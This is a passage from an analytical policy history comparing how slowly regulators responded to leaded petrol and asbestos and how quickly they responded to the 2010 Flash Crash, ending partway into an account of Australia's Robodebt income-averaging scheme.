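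That spring, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that cars would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year if all American petrol contained the additive. By the early 1970s they emitted about 200,000 tons a year. Because lead accumulates in the body, Aub thought someone should first prove the lead dust harmless.

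Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati who advised the industry, put the burden of proof on those who claimed harm. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, distribution would stop "from that moment", but he insisted that so useful a material should not be discarded "on the basis of opinions". Under this rule, a lack of evidence counts in favor of continued sale, so a manufacturer gains nothing by looking for harm and may lose a great deal if it finds any. DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in 1974.

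Rosner and Markowitz write that most public health professionals nevertheless agreed with Kehoe that a ban required strong proof. Some had private doubts. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department defended leaded petrol in public and was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. He wrote privately that he could agree lead did not belong in the human body, but feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

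Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men in seven months, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and it asked Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Congress never funded the research, and sales resumed in 1926.

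Historians disagree about whether the United States had a real alternative to leaded petrol. Rosner and Markowitz credit tetraethyl lead with making the modern automobile possible. Kovarik argues that this repeats a false industry claim, because Midgley had described ethyl alcohol and benzene as effective antiknock agents before he told chemists in 1925 that only lead would work. According to a US Commerce Department report from the same year, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Kovarik's evidence settles whether alternatives were technically possible, but their cost is less clear. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) includes Midgley's estimate that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while Ford told a member of the committee that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents. Benzene also turned out to cause cancer.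 A safer fuel was therefore available in 1925, though probably at a higher price.

### Forty years of evidence from one laboratory

For the next four decades the industry paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol, and most of the money went to Kehoe. He directed a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had endowed, and was also Ethyl's medical director.

Kehoe's central argument began with workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. He found lead in their bodies too and concluded that some lead was normal. Critics pointed out that these men worked in a contaminated building, so he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) explains that the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead, and that lead in Kehoe's chemicals and laboratory air raised his readings. Kehoe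 inferred from these measurements that lead was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL) for adults.

Each step in this argument was weak, because a common substance is not necessarily natural and a natural one can still do harm. But no independent group had data to challenge Kehoe's. Federal agencies also helped to protect the product. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging Ethyl petrol, which the commission called entirely safe. When a U.S. Public Health Service committee met in January 1959 to consider raising the permitted amount of lead by a third, its background reading still included the government's bulletins from 1925 and 1926.

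The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson had dated the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, and had found so much stray lead in his laboratory that he had to build an ultraclean room to get accurate readings. He later used the same methods on Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient human remains. In 1965 he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely typical of a polluted world. Needleman's 1998 article puts the modern human lead burden at 100 times the natural level, while the chapter by Needleman and Gee puts it at 600 times. By either estimate, everyone Kehoe studied had already been exposed to lead pollution.

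Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson replied a week later that health agencies should not decide questions of public health jointly with the industry.

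### Catalytic converters and the federal limit

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was set up. The agency had the power that Cumming had lacked, and soon had a reason to use it that was unrelated to lead's effects on health. To meet the act's limits on carbon monoxide and smog, car makers chose the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to help turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so new cars needed petrol with almost no lead. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted lead removed from petrol.

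The converters alone would have ended leaded petrol only as fast as drivers scrapped their old cars, so the agency also proposed a limit on lead in petrol for health reasons. Two young employees who drafted the limit also wanted it in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. They describe the dispute over it in Bridbord and Hanson (2009), *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

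The EPA based the limit on a broad set of studies showing that dirt and dust near busy roads contained high levels of lead and that young children swallowed it. Patterson's findings also supported the limit, but the agency chose not to rely on them. They could not be tied to particular amounts of lead in petrol, and the industry had attacked them so heavily that a court challenge might have overturned the rule. The agency also dropped the formula linking lead in air to lead in blood that it had used in its first proposal, because independent scientists found it unreliable.

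Much of the government disagreed. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some specialists feared that the campaign would divert money from removing lead paint, which caused the worst poisonings. An environmental group obtained a court order requiring the EPA to decide, and on 6 December 1973 the agency issued a rule intended to cut lead emissions to 60–65% below 1971 levels by 1980.

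Ethyl and DuPont sued. A panel of three judges set the regulation aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976, holding that under the Clean Air Act regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The court thus rejected Kehoe's rule. The agency had to show a significant risk, but it did not have to wait for proof of injury.

Lead's effect on catalytic converters mattered in Europe too. Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976, but Britain moved more slowly. In 1983 a British health campaign and an approaching election pushed the government to seek lead-free petrol across the European Community. The Commission at first reacted negatively, but Germany then backed the proposal, mainly because it wanted converters to protect its dying forests. Nigel Haigh, whose account appears in Needleman and Gee's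 chapter, attributes the 1985 directive to the coincidence of British concern about health and German concern about forests.

### Needleman's study and the fall in blood lead

The best-known evidence of harm to apparently healthy children came six years after the American rule, in a study published in 1979. Lead leaves the blood within weeks but stays in teeth, so Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, used milk teeth to measure past exposure. His team collected them from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, then compared 58 children whose teeth contained the most lead with 100 whose teeth contained the least, none of whom had symptoms of lead poisoning. After the researchers allowed for differences such as the mother's intelligence and education, the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test. Teachers, who did not know the lead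 levels, also reported more distraction and disorder among children with more lead in their teeth.

The industry called the difference small, which is true for one child, but it matters across a population. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. Lowering every score by five points would raise the share below 70 to 4.8% and cut the share above 130 to 1.0%.

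The study was observational, so it could not prove that lead caused the difference, and critics disputed Needleman's statistics for years. Later research supported him. A 2005 pooled analysis of seven groups of children found that a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 µg/dL was associated with a loss of about six IQ points.

Meanwhile, the phase-down provided evidence that leaded petrol was raising blood lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and average blood lead fell by 37%. In the late 1970s, 77.8% of American children aged one to five had blood lead of at least 10 µg/dL, compared with 4.4% in the early 1990s. Canners and paint makers were also using less lead, so petrol does not explain the whole decline. But blood lead followed petrol lead closely over time, and it also fell in countries such as Mexico, India and Thailand after they removed lead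 from petrol at different times, so coincidence is very unlikely.

Bridbord and Hanson point out that researchers could not have identified the effects of blood lead levels below 10 µg/dL before the phase-down, because almost every American child was above that level and they had no less exposed group for comparison. Researchers could therefore produce some of the proof the industry demanded only after governments had acted.

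The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles at the end of 1995. A United Nations partnership launched in 2002 aimed to stop such sales worldwide by the end of 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*. Algeria, the last country still selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### Asbestos and the promise of dust control

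Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibers resist heat and can be woven, sprayed or mixed into cement. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust injured workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Soon afterwards a London physician, Montague Murray, treated a dying asbestos worker who said that the other men from his workroom were already dead. Murray told a government committee about the case in 1906, but the committee did not add asbestos disease to the list of diseases that qualified for compensation.

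In 1930, the government inspectors Edward Merewether and Charles Price published Britain's first systematic study of asbestos workers. About a quarter of the 363 workers in the study had asbestosis, and the share rose steeply with years of employment. Regulations presented to Parliament in 1931 required factories to extract dust from the most hazardous processes, and Merewether and Price expected the disease to decline greatly within about a decade.

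For a long time the evidence seemed to show that dust rules had made asbestos factories safer. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist, followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of an asbestos factory. In 1955 he reported 39 deaths among them, compared with 15.4 expected from national rates. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that 11 of the men died from lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. But Doll also found that the risk was lower for men who had spent fewer years in the factory before the rules took effect, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the problem came from past conditions.

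That reading overlooked how slowly the cancers develop. Mesothelioma, the other main asbestos cancer, usually appears 20 to 40 years after exposure, according to *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*. In 1955 the new rules were only about 24 years old, so most of the cancers that the cleaner factories would cause had yet to appear. Better dust control could even make cancer more visible, since workers who did not die young of asbestosis lived long enough to develop cancer.

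The rules also applied mainly to factories, while much of the exposure happened elsewhere. In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all in people with probable exposure to blue asbestos. Some had never worked with it and had only lived near the mines as children. Irving Selikoff's 1964 study of American insulation workers, who used asbestos products on building sites and in shipyards, found far more lung cancer than expected. South African asbestos production still kept growing until 1977.

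Britain tightened its rules in 1969, limiting most asbestos to two fibers per milliliter of air. The limit was meant to prevent nearly all asbestosis. In 1978 the epidemiologist Julian Peto estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at that level might eventually kill about one man in ten.

### From dust limits to bans

Cancer specialists had suspected that asbestos caused lung cancer well before Doll. Pathologists described lung cancer in people with asbestosis from the mid-1930s, and in 1943 the German government made the combination a compensable disease. Experts elsewhere remained divided. Cureton (1948) noted in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* that recent reviews had reached different conclusions, partly because there were few asbestos workers and even fewer published autopsies.

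Asbestos companies added to the uncertainty. From 1936, American firms paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York on condition that they controlled publication. The report that appeared in 1951 left out the tumors that the researchers had seen in mice. Turner & Newall, the British company whose workers Doll studied, tried to stop him from publishing. But unlike Ethyl, the asbestos companies never had a near-monopoly on research, because factory inspectors and hospital pathologists kept producing their own evidence.

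Asbestos bans came one product and one country at a time. Denmark prohibited asbestos insulation in 1972, and Iceland adopted the first general ban, with exceptions, in 1983. The European Community restricted blue asbestos the same year. Britain banned the last common type, white asbestos (chrysotile), in 1999, and an EU directive from that year required all member states to do the same by 2005.

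The United States tried to ban asbestos earlier but failed. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers challenged it, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection, so it could not impose a ban without first showing that partial controls would be inadequate. The court found that the EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing and had not properly considered measures in between.

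The court also objected to the cost. By the agency's figures, the rule would save between 148 and 202 lives for $450–800 million, or very roughly $2–5 million per life. The judges pointed to three products for which the cost was $30–40 million per life. That was a good argument for exempting those products but a much weaker one against the whole rule.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, but gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to replace the asbestos in their equipment. Industry groups sued again. In June 2025 the agency told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it abandoned that plan in July. At that point the rule was in force and the lawsuit was still pending.

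### Where the time went

The two materials lost their time at different stages. The table treats asbestosis and the asbestos cancers separately because scientists recognized them decades apart.

| Harm | Early warning | Established cause | First binding rule | Measured fall | Recognition, decision and effect delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922, Clark's letter | 1977, EPA scientific assessment | 1973, EPA limit | 1980, blood lead | 55, −4 and 7 years |
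| Asbestosis, Britain | 1898, Deane's report | 1930, government study | 1931, factory dust rules | 1955, Doll's comparison | 32, 1 and at most 24 years |
| Asbestos cancers, Britain | About 1935, autopsy reports | 1965, European Environment Agency's date | 1969, wider dust rules | About 2021, mesothelioma deaths | 30, 4 and about 52 years |

The petrol row omits the local bans of the 1920s, which were soon lifted. Its decision delay is negative because the EPA acted before its own full assessment accepted the harm. The American response was therefore precautionary in a legal sense, but it came 51 years after the warning. The science was late largely because no independent researchers had done the work that the 1926 committee requested. Some of the missing knowledge was hard to get, including Patterson's ultraclean measurements and the effects at very low doses. It would have been much easier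 to follow garage workers for 20 years or test children who lived beside busy roads, and as early as 1943 physicians had reported lasting damage in children who survived lead poisoning. Most of the recognition delay therefore reflects who paid for research and who controlled its publication.

The government issued a rule on asbestosis a year after its own study, but the rule was too narrow to end the danger. Doll's comparison is only indirect evidence of the rule's effect, because he measured cancer rather than asbestosis and workers had probably been breathing less dust for years.

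The short decision delay for the cancers is misleading because the 1969 rules still allowed dangerous exposure. Britain introduced a ban 34 years after the cause was known, and the United States did so after 59 years. British asbestos use fell from the 1970s, but annual deaths from mesothelioma rose from 153 in 1968 to about 2,500 in the 2010s before they began to decline.

Historians still disagree about how much of this anyone could have prevented. Geoffrey Tweedale, in *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* (2000), used Turner & Newall's files to argue that the company evaded the dust rules, resisted compensation and played down the risk of cancer. Peter Bartrip replied in *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001) that British regulators and manufacturers mostly behaved reasonably by the standards and knowledge of their time. Bartrip's defense is strongest for the 1930s, when dust control was a sensible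 response to asbestosis, and weakest after 1965, by which time scientists had linked asbestos to mesothelioma in people who had never worked in an asbestos factory.

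## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Regulators responded to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, far faster than to CFCs, lead or asbestos. American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. Five weeks later, regulators approved a rule to interrupt such falls. They published their account of the cause almost four months after that, and researchers still dispute it.

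The crash was a systemic failure in which automated traders reacted to one another, and it could happen without a fault in any single program. It is a precedent for AI-enabled systemic failure rather than an example, because the program at the center of the official account followed a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator. Chin points out that although prices collapsed in minutes, the shift to automated trading behind the collapse took years.

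### The official account

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It lets investors bet on the index, or protect themselves against a fall in it, without trading 500 different shares. Each E-mini was worth about $55,000 at the time. Its price usually moves before share prices, which follow because traders called arbitrageurs profit from any gap between the two by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

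Many of the traders in this market were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They hold contracts only briefly, so they can pass them from a seller to a buyer who arrives a little later, but they won't accumulate large numbers of them.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The company set its program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute,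 regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, which took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

At first high-frequency traders and others bought the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought them while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had accumulated, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, a rapid resale that the staffs compared to a game of hot potato.

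Too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. According to the official account quoted in Mother Jones (2010), investors with a lasting reason to sell had sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts by 2:45, while those with a lasting reason to buy had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

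At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when waiting orders would otherwise set off a chain of trades outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price steadied, began to rise, and by 3:08 was close to its level before the drop.

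Individual shares had no such pause. Many automated firms stopped trading them, and for some shares the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", which dealers posted at absurd prices only to meet a formal duty to quote. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

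### How an order tied to volume speeds up

According to the official account, the fund's program sold faster because other traders were reselling its contracts. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. It sells 900 contracts in the first minute. If the buyers keep them, the total for that minute is 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute and soon settles at 989 a minute.

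Now suppose that fast traders resell the contracts to one another, so that each contract changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, in the next it sells:

0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × *s*)

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resale) | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
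| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | 5,280 |

With six trades per contract, sales level off at about 1,957 a minute, but with twelve they keep growing. Each contract sold then adds 12 to the volume, and 9% of 12 is 1.08, so every sale leads to slightly more than one further sale a minute later. Sales keep growing whenever there are more than about 11 trades per contract (1/0.09).

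The number of investors who want to hold the contracts is the same in all three rows. The program's designers had used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, and resale made volume misleading. FIA, a futures industry association, reported CFTC staff figures showing that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its average even as buy orders dwindled. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. The example leaves out bargain hunters, whom falling prices would normally attract but who were scarce that afternoon.

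### Disputed causes

Critics have questioned how much the fund's order mattered. The program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, after the pause, while prices were recovering, so the order could not have brought down the market without a shortage of buyers. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the fund's own trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

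Others blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from the three days before the crash, then examined their trading on 6 May. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. The relationship between their holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. Their usual trading did not help the market, however, because it included aggressively selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. These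 findings fit the official account but do not independently support it, because the CFTC and SEC staffs had relied partly on an early draft of the same research.

A third explanation is that the market was too fragmented. Investors could trade the same American share on many exchanges and private venues, and they relied on arbitrageurs to keep its prices in line. An article in INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to collapse. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, call their own evidence for this explanation suggestive. Fragmentation is compatible with the official account, since it could explain why one large sale did so much damage.

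In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the official account had not mentioned, of an illegal practice known as spoofing. Sarao traded E-minis from his home in west London. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to lead to a trade. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy for less. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he switched the program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010, and while it was active its orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the market on average.

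The CFTC's complaint alleged that Sarao's activity had "directly contributed" to the crash (quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*). Prosecutors made a similar claim when he pleaded guilty in November 2016 (Fortune, 2016). But the plea agreement's account of his scheme doesn't say that he caused the crash, and the spoofing charge he admitted concerned a day in 2014. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes this leniency to his help in identifying other market cheats.

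Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation against the E-mini order records, millisecond by millisecond. Orders far from the market price, like many of Sarao's, had little or no relationship to later price movements, and the researchers thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They could not rule it out, because another firm's program might have monitored such orders and left the market in response, and outsiders have no access to the code.

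Aldrich and colleagues also raised a doubt about the five-second pause. During the crash, some reported prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the lag reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Because the labeling began shortly after the pause, we can't tell from the timing which of the two brought buyers back, or whether both were necessary. The researchers called this finding preliminary. Some individual shares, which were not paused, kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover, which is some evidence that the pause helped. But the E-mini is so heavily traded that it might have recovered first even without the pause.

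### From pauses to price bands

Within about two weeks of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had proposed trading pauses for individual stocks, and the SEC had asked for public comment. The SEC approved the pauses on 10 June 2010. If the price of a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every American exchange would have to stop trading it for five minutes.

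| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary official findings | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| SEC approves pauses for S&P 500 stocks | 10 June 2010 | 35 days |
| SEC extends the pauses to about 1,000 stocks and some funds | 10 September 2010 | 127 days |
| Final official account | 30 September 2010 | 147 days |
| SEC approves price bands | Mid-2012 | About 2 years |
| Price bands take effect | April 2013 | About 3 years |
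| Brokers begin reporting to the consolidated audit trail | June 2020 | About 10 years |

If the cause is dated from the official account, the decision delay was minus 112 days, because the decision came before the account. The response looks slower if counted from an earlier warning. After the crash of October 1987, a presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady put part of the blame on automatic selling that ignored price, and recommended trading halts. Exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988 but did not adopt pauses for single stocks until 22 years later. The market-wide halts were not triggered on 6 May 2010 because they required a fall of at least 10%, or 20% after 2:30 p.m.

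A pause started only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could stop a healthy stock. The first pause, in June 2010, followed erroneous trades in the Washington Post Company at about twice the going price. Price bands prevent such trades. Exchanges set them at 5% above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, or 10% for less heavily traded securities, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*. A heavily traded stock that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. Such a band would have ruled out Accenture's one-cent trades. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to a 7% fall.

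The consolidated audit trail is a single database of orders and trades across all American stock and options markets. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, the month of the crash. Its staff then spent months piecing together records from many venues, which showed why they needed the database. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Disputes over cost and the security of customers' personal data delayed the project, and in 2019 the exchanges replaced the contractor. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, and the part that identifies customers followed in 2024.

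### How the limits performed

The effect delay is hard to measure because crashes of this kind are too rare to show a trend. The price bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening because of worries about China's economy. The bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single one. The bands prevented anyone from selling a large company's shares for a cent, but the pauses created a new problem. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks by trading one against the other. With some funds or their stocks paused, they could not be sure of completing both trades, so many held back. Some funds fell by about a third while the stocks they held fell much less. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a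 pause.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time trading stopped across the market for 15 minutes. The halts showed that trading could be stopped and restarted in an orderly way, although the index still finished 12% down on 16 March. They were a poor test of whether a halt can stop a flash crash, because investors had real reasons to sell, and a pause can only correct a fall that happens because buyers have no time to react.

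### Why action came before agreement on the cause

The SEC could act early because a pause does not depend on any one theory of the crash. It is triggered by the price and gives buyers time to return, whether the fall began with a clumsy sale, a spoofer or a breakdown between exchanges. When the CFTC changed its account of the causes in 2015 and accused Sarao, the pause rules did not need to change. A mistaken pause also stops trading in only one stock for five minutes, so by Bradford Hill's reasoning about precautions that do little harm if mistaken, slight evidence was enough to justify the rule.

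The regulators also had authority and a model to copy. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no power to stop shipments of leaded petrol, but in 2010 the SEC could approve binding rules for every US stock exchange. Market-wide halts had existed since 1988, and CME's safeguard appeared to have worked on 6 May. In its response to the official account, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME urged other markets to adopt similar pauses. CME had an obvious interest in recommending its own system, but that interest gave it a reason to support action.

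The losses were also easy to see. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) reported that market value fell by $862 billion in 20 minutes. Most of it came back quickly, but the exchanges had to cancel thousands of trades, and brokers had customers whose shares had sold automatically at absurd prices. The exchanges wanted a remedy because they earn money when investors trust the market enough to trade. By contrast, the makers of tetraethyl lead had profited from the product that did the harm, and the people it harmed could not see the damage.

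The audit trail helps to separate these explanations. The same regulator pursued it with the same powers after the same crash, but it took ten years, while the pause rule took five weeks. So legal power and a conspicuous disaster were not enough to produce a quick response. The audit trail was also expensive, had no ready-made version, and offered little direct benefit to the firms that had to pay for it. This is only one comparison, though, and building a huge database would take longer than writing a pause rule.

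### What the pauses left unsolved

The pauses limited sudden price movements but did not address their causes. Stocks continued to trade across many venues, and high-frequency traders had no new obligation to keep buying in a falling market. The SEC did ban stub quotes in November 2010. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan found that fragmentation was important in explaining the extreme price movements. He concluded that the reforms should help but that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash.

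The single-stock rules did not protect other markets. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within minutes, with no news to explain it. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal" in automated markets.

The pauses also did not settle who is responsible when many programs, each working as its owner intended, together cause a crash. Courts could punish Sarao because spoofing was illegal in itself, so prosecutors never had to prove that it caused the crash. No comparable offense covered the fund's sale or the high-frequency traders' resale. Draft European Union guidelines on reporting AI incidents have the same gap. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes them for assuming a single faulty system.

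## Automated benefit enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

Unlike the regulators who responded to the Flash Crash, the governments in two welfare scandals of the 2010s were responsible for correcting harm that their own systems had caused. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money that many of them did not owe. In the Netherlands, the tax office reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit from parents over small errors, and used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check. Lawyers could determine in weeks whether the state was allowed to do this, but it took years for their answer to change anything.

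### How income averaging created false debts

Robodebt used simple automated rules, not machine learning. The main rule was *income averaging*. Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. The tax office held figures for longer periods, usually a year. Robodebt spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme.

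Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages but can be badly wrong for others. In a simplified example with invented benefit rules, a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$2,000 in each. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives A$550 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

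| Each fortnight out of work | Actual | Assumed by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, although she received only A$7,150 and was entitled to all of it. A 10% penalty fee would raise the demand to A$6,435.

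Irregular earnings were normal among the people Robodebt checked. An analysis by Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The government had similar evidence before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some people whose debts were miscalculated may still have owed a different amount.

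Officials had also used averaging before Robodebt, but only occasionally, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt dropped those safeguards and applied averaging on a huge scale. It also checked income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left long before.

### Legal advice and the 2015 launch

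The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, learned of the idea in October 2014 and asked its own lawyers for advice. They said that debts based on averaged income might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* notes that investigators later found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation.

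In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received the same warning in a briefing and approved further work on the plan. In the proposal it had drafted for Cabinet by early March, Human Services did not mention averaging and claimed no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

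A manual version began in July 2015, and the online system followed a year later. In the pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when Human Services tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. This should have worried the department, because people who did not reply could be given a debt calculated from averaged income. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

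### The missed chances of 2017

By the end of 2016, the media were widely reporting complaints about false debts. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that covered whether the scheme was legal. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. It later sent the advice with a new opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to Social Services' concerns.

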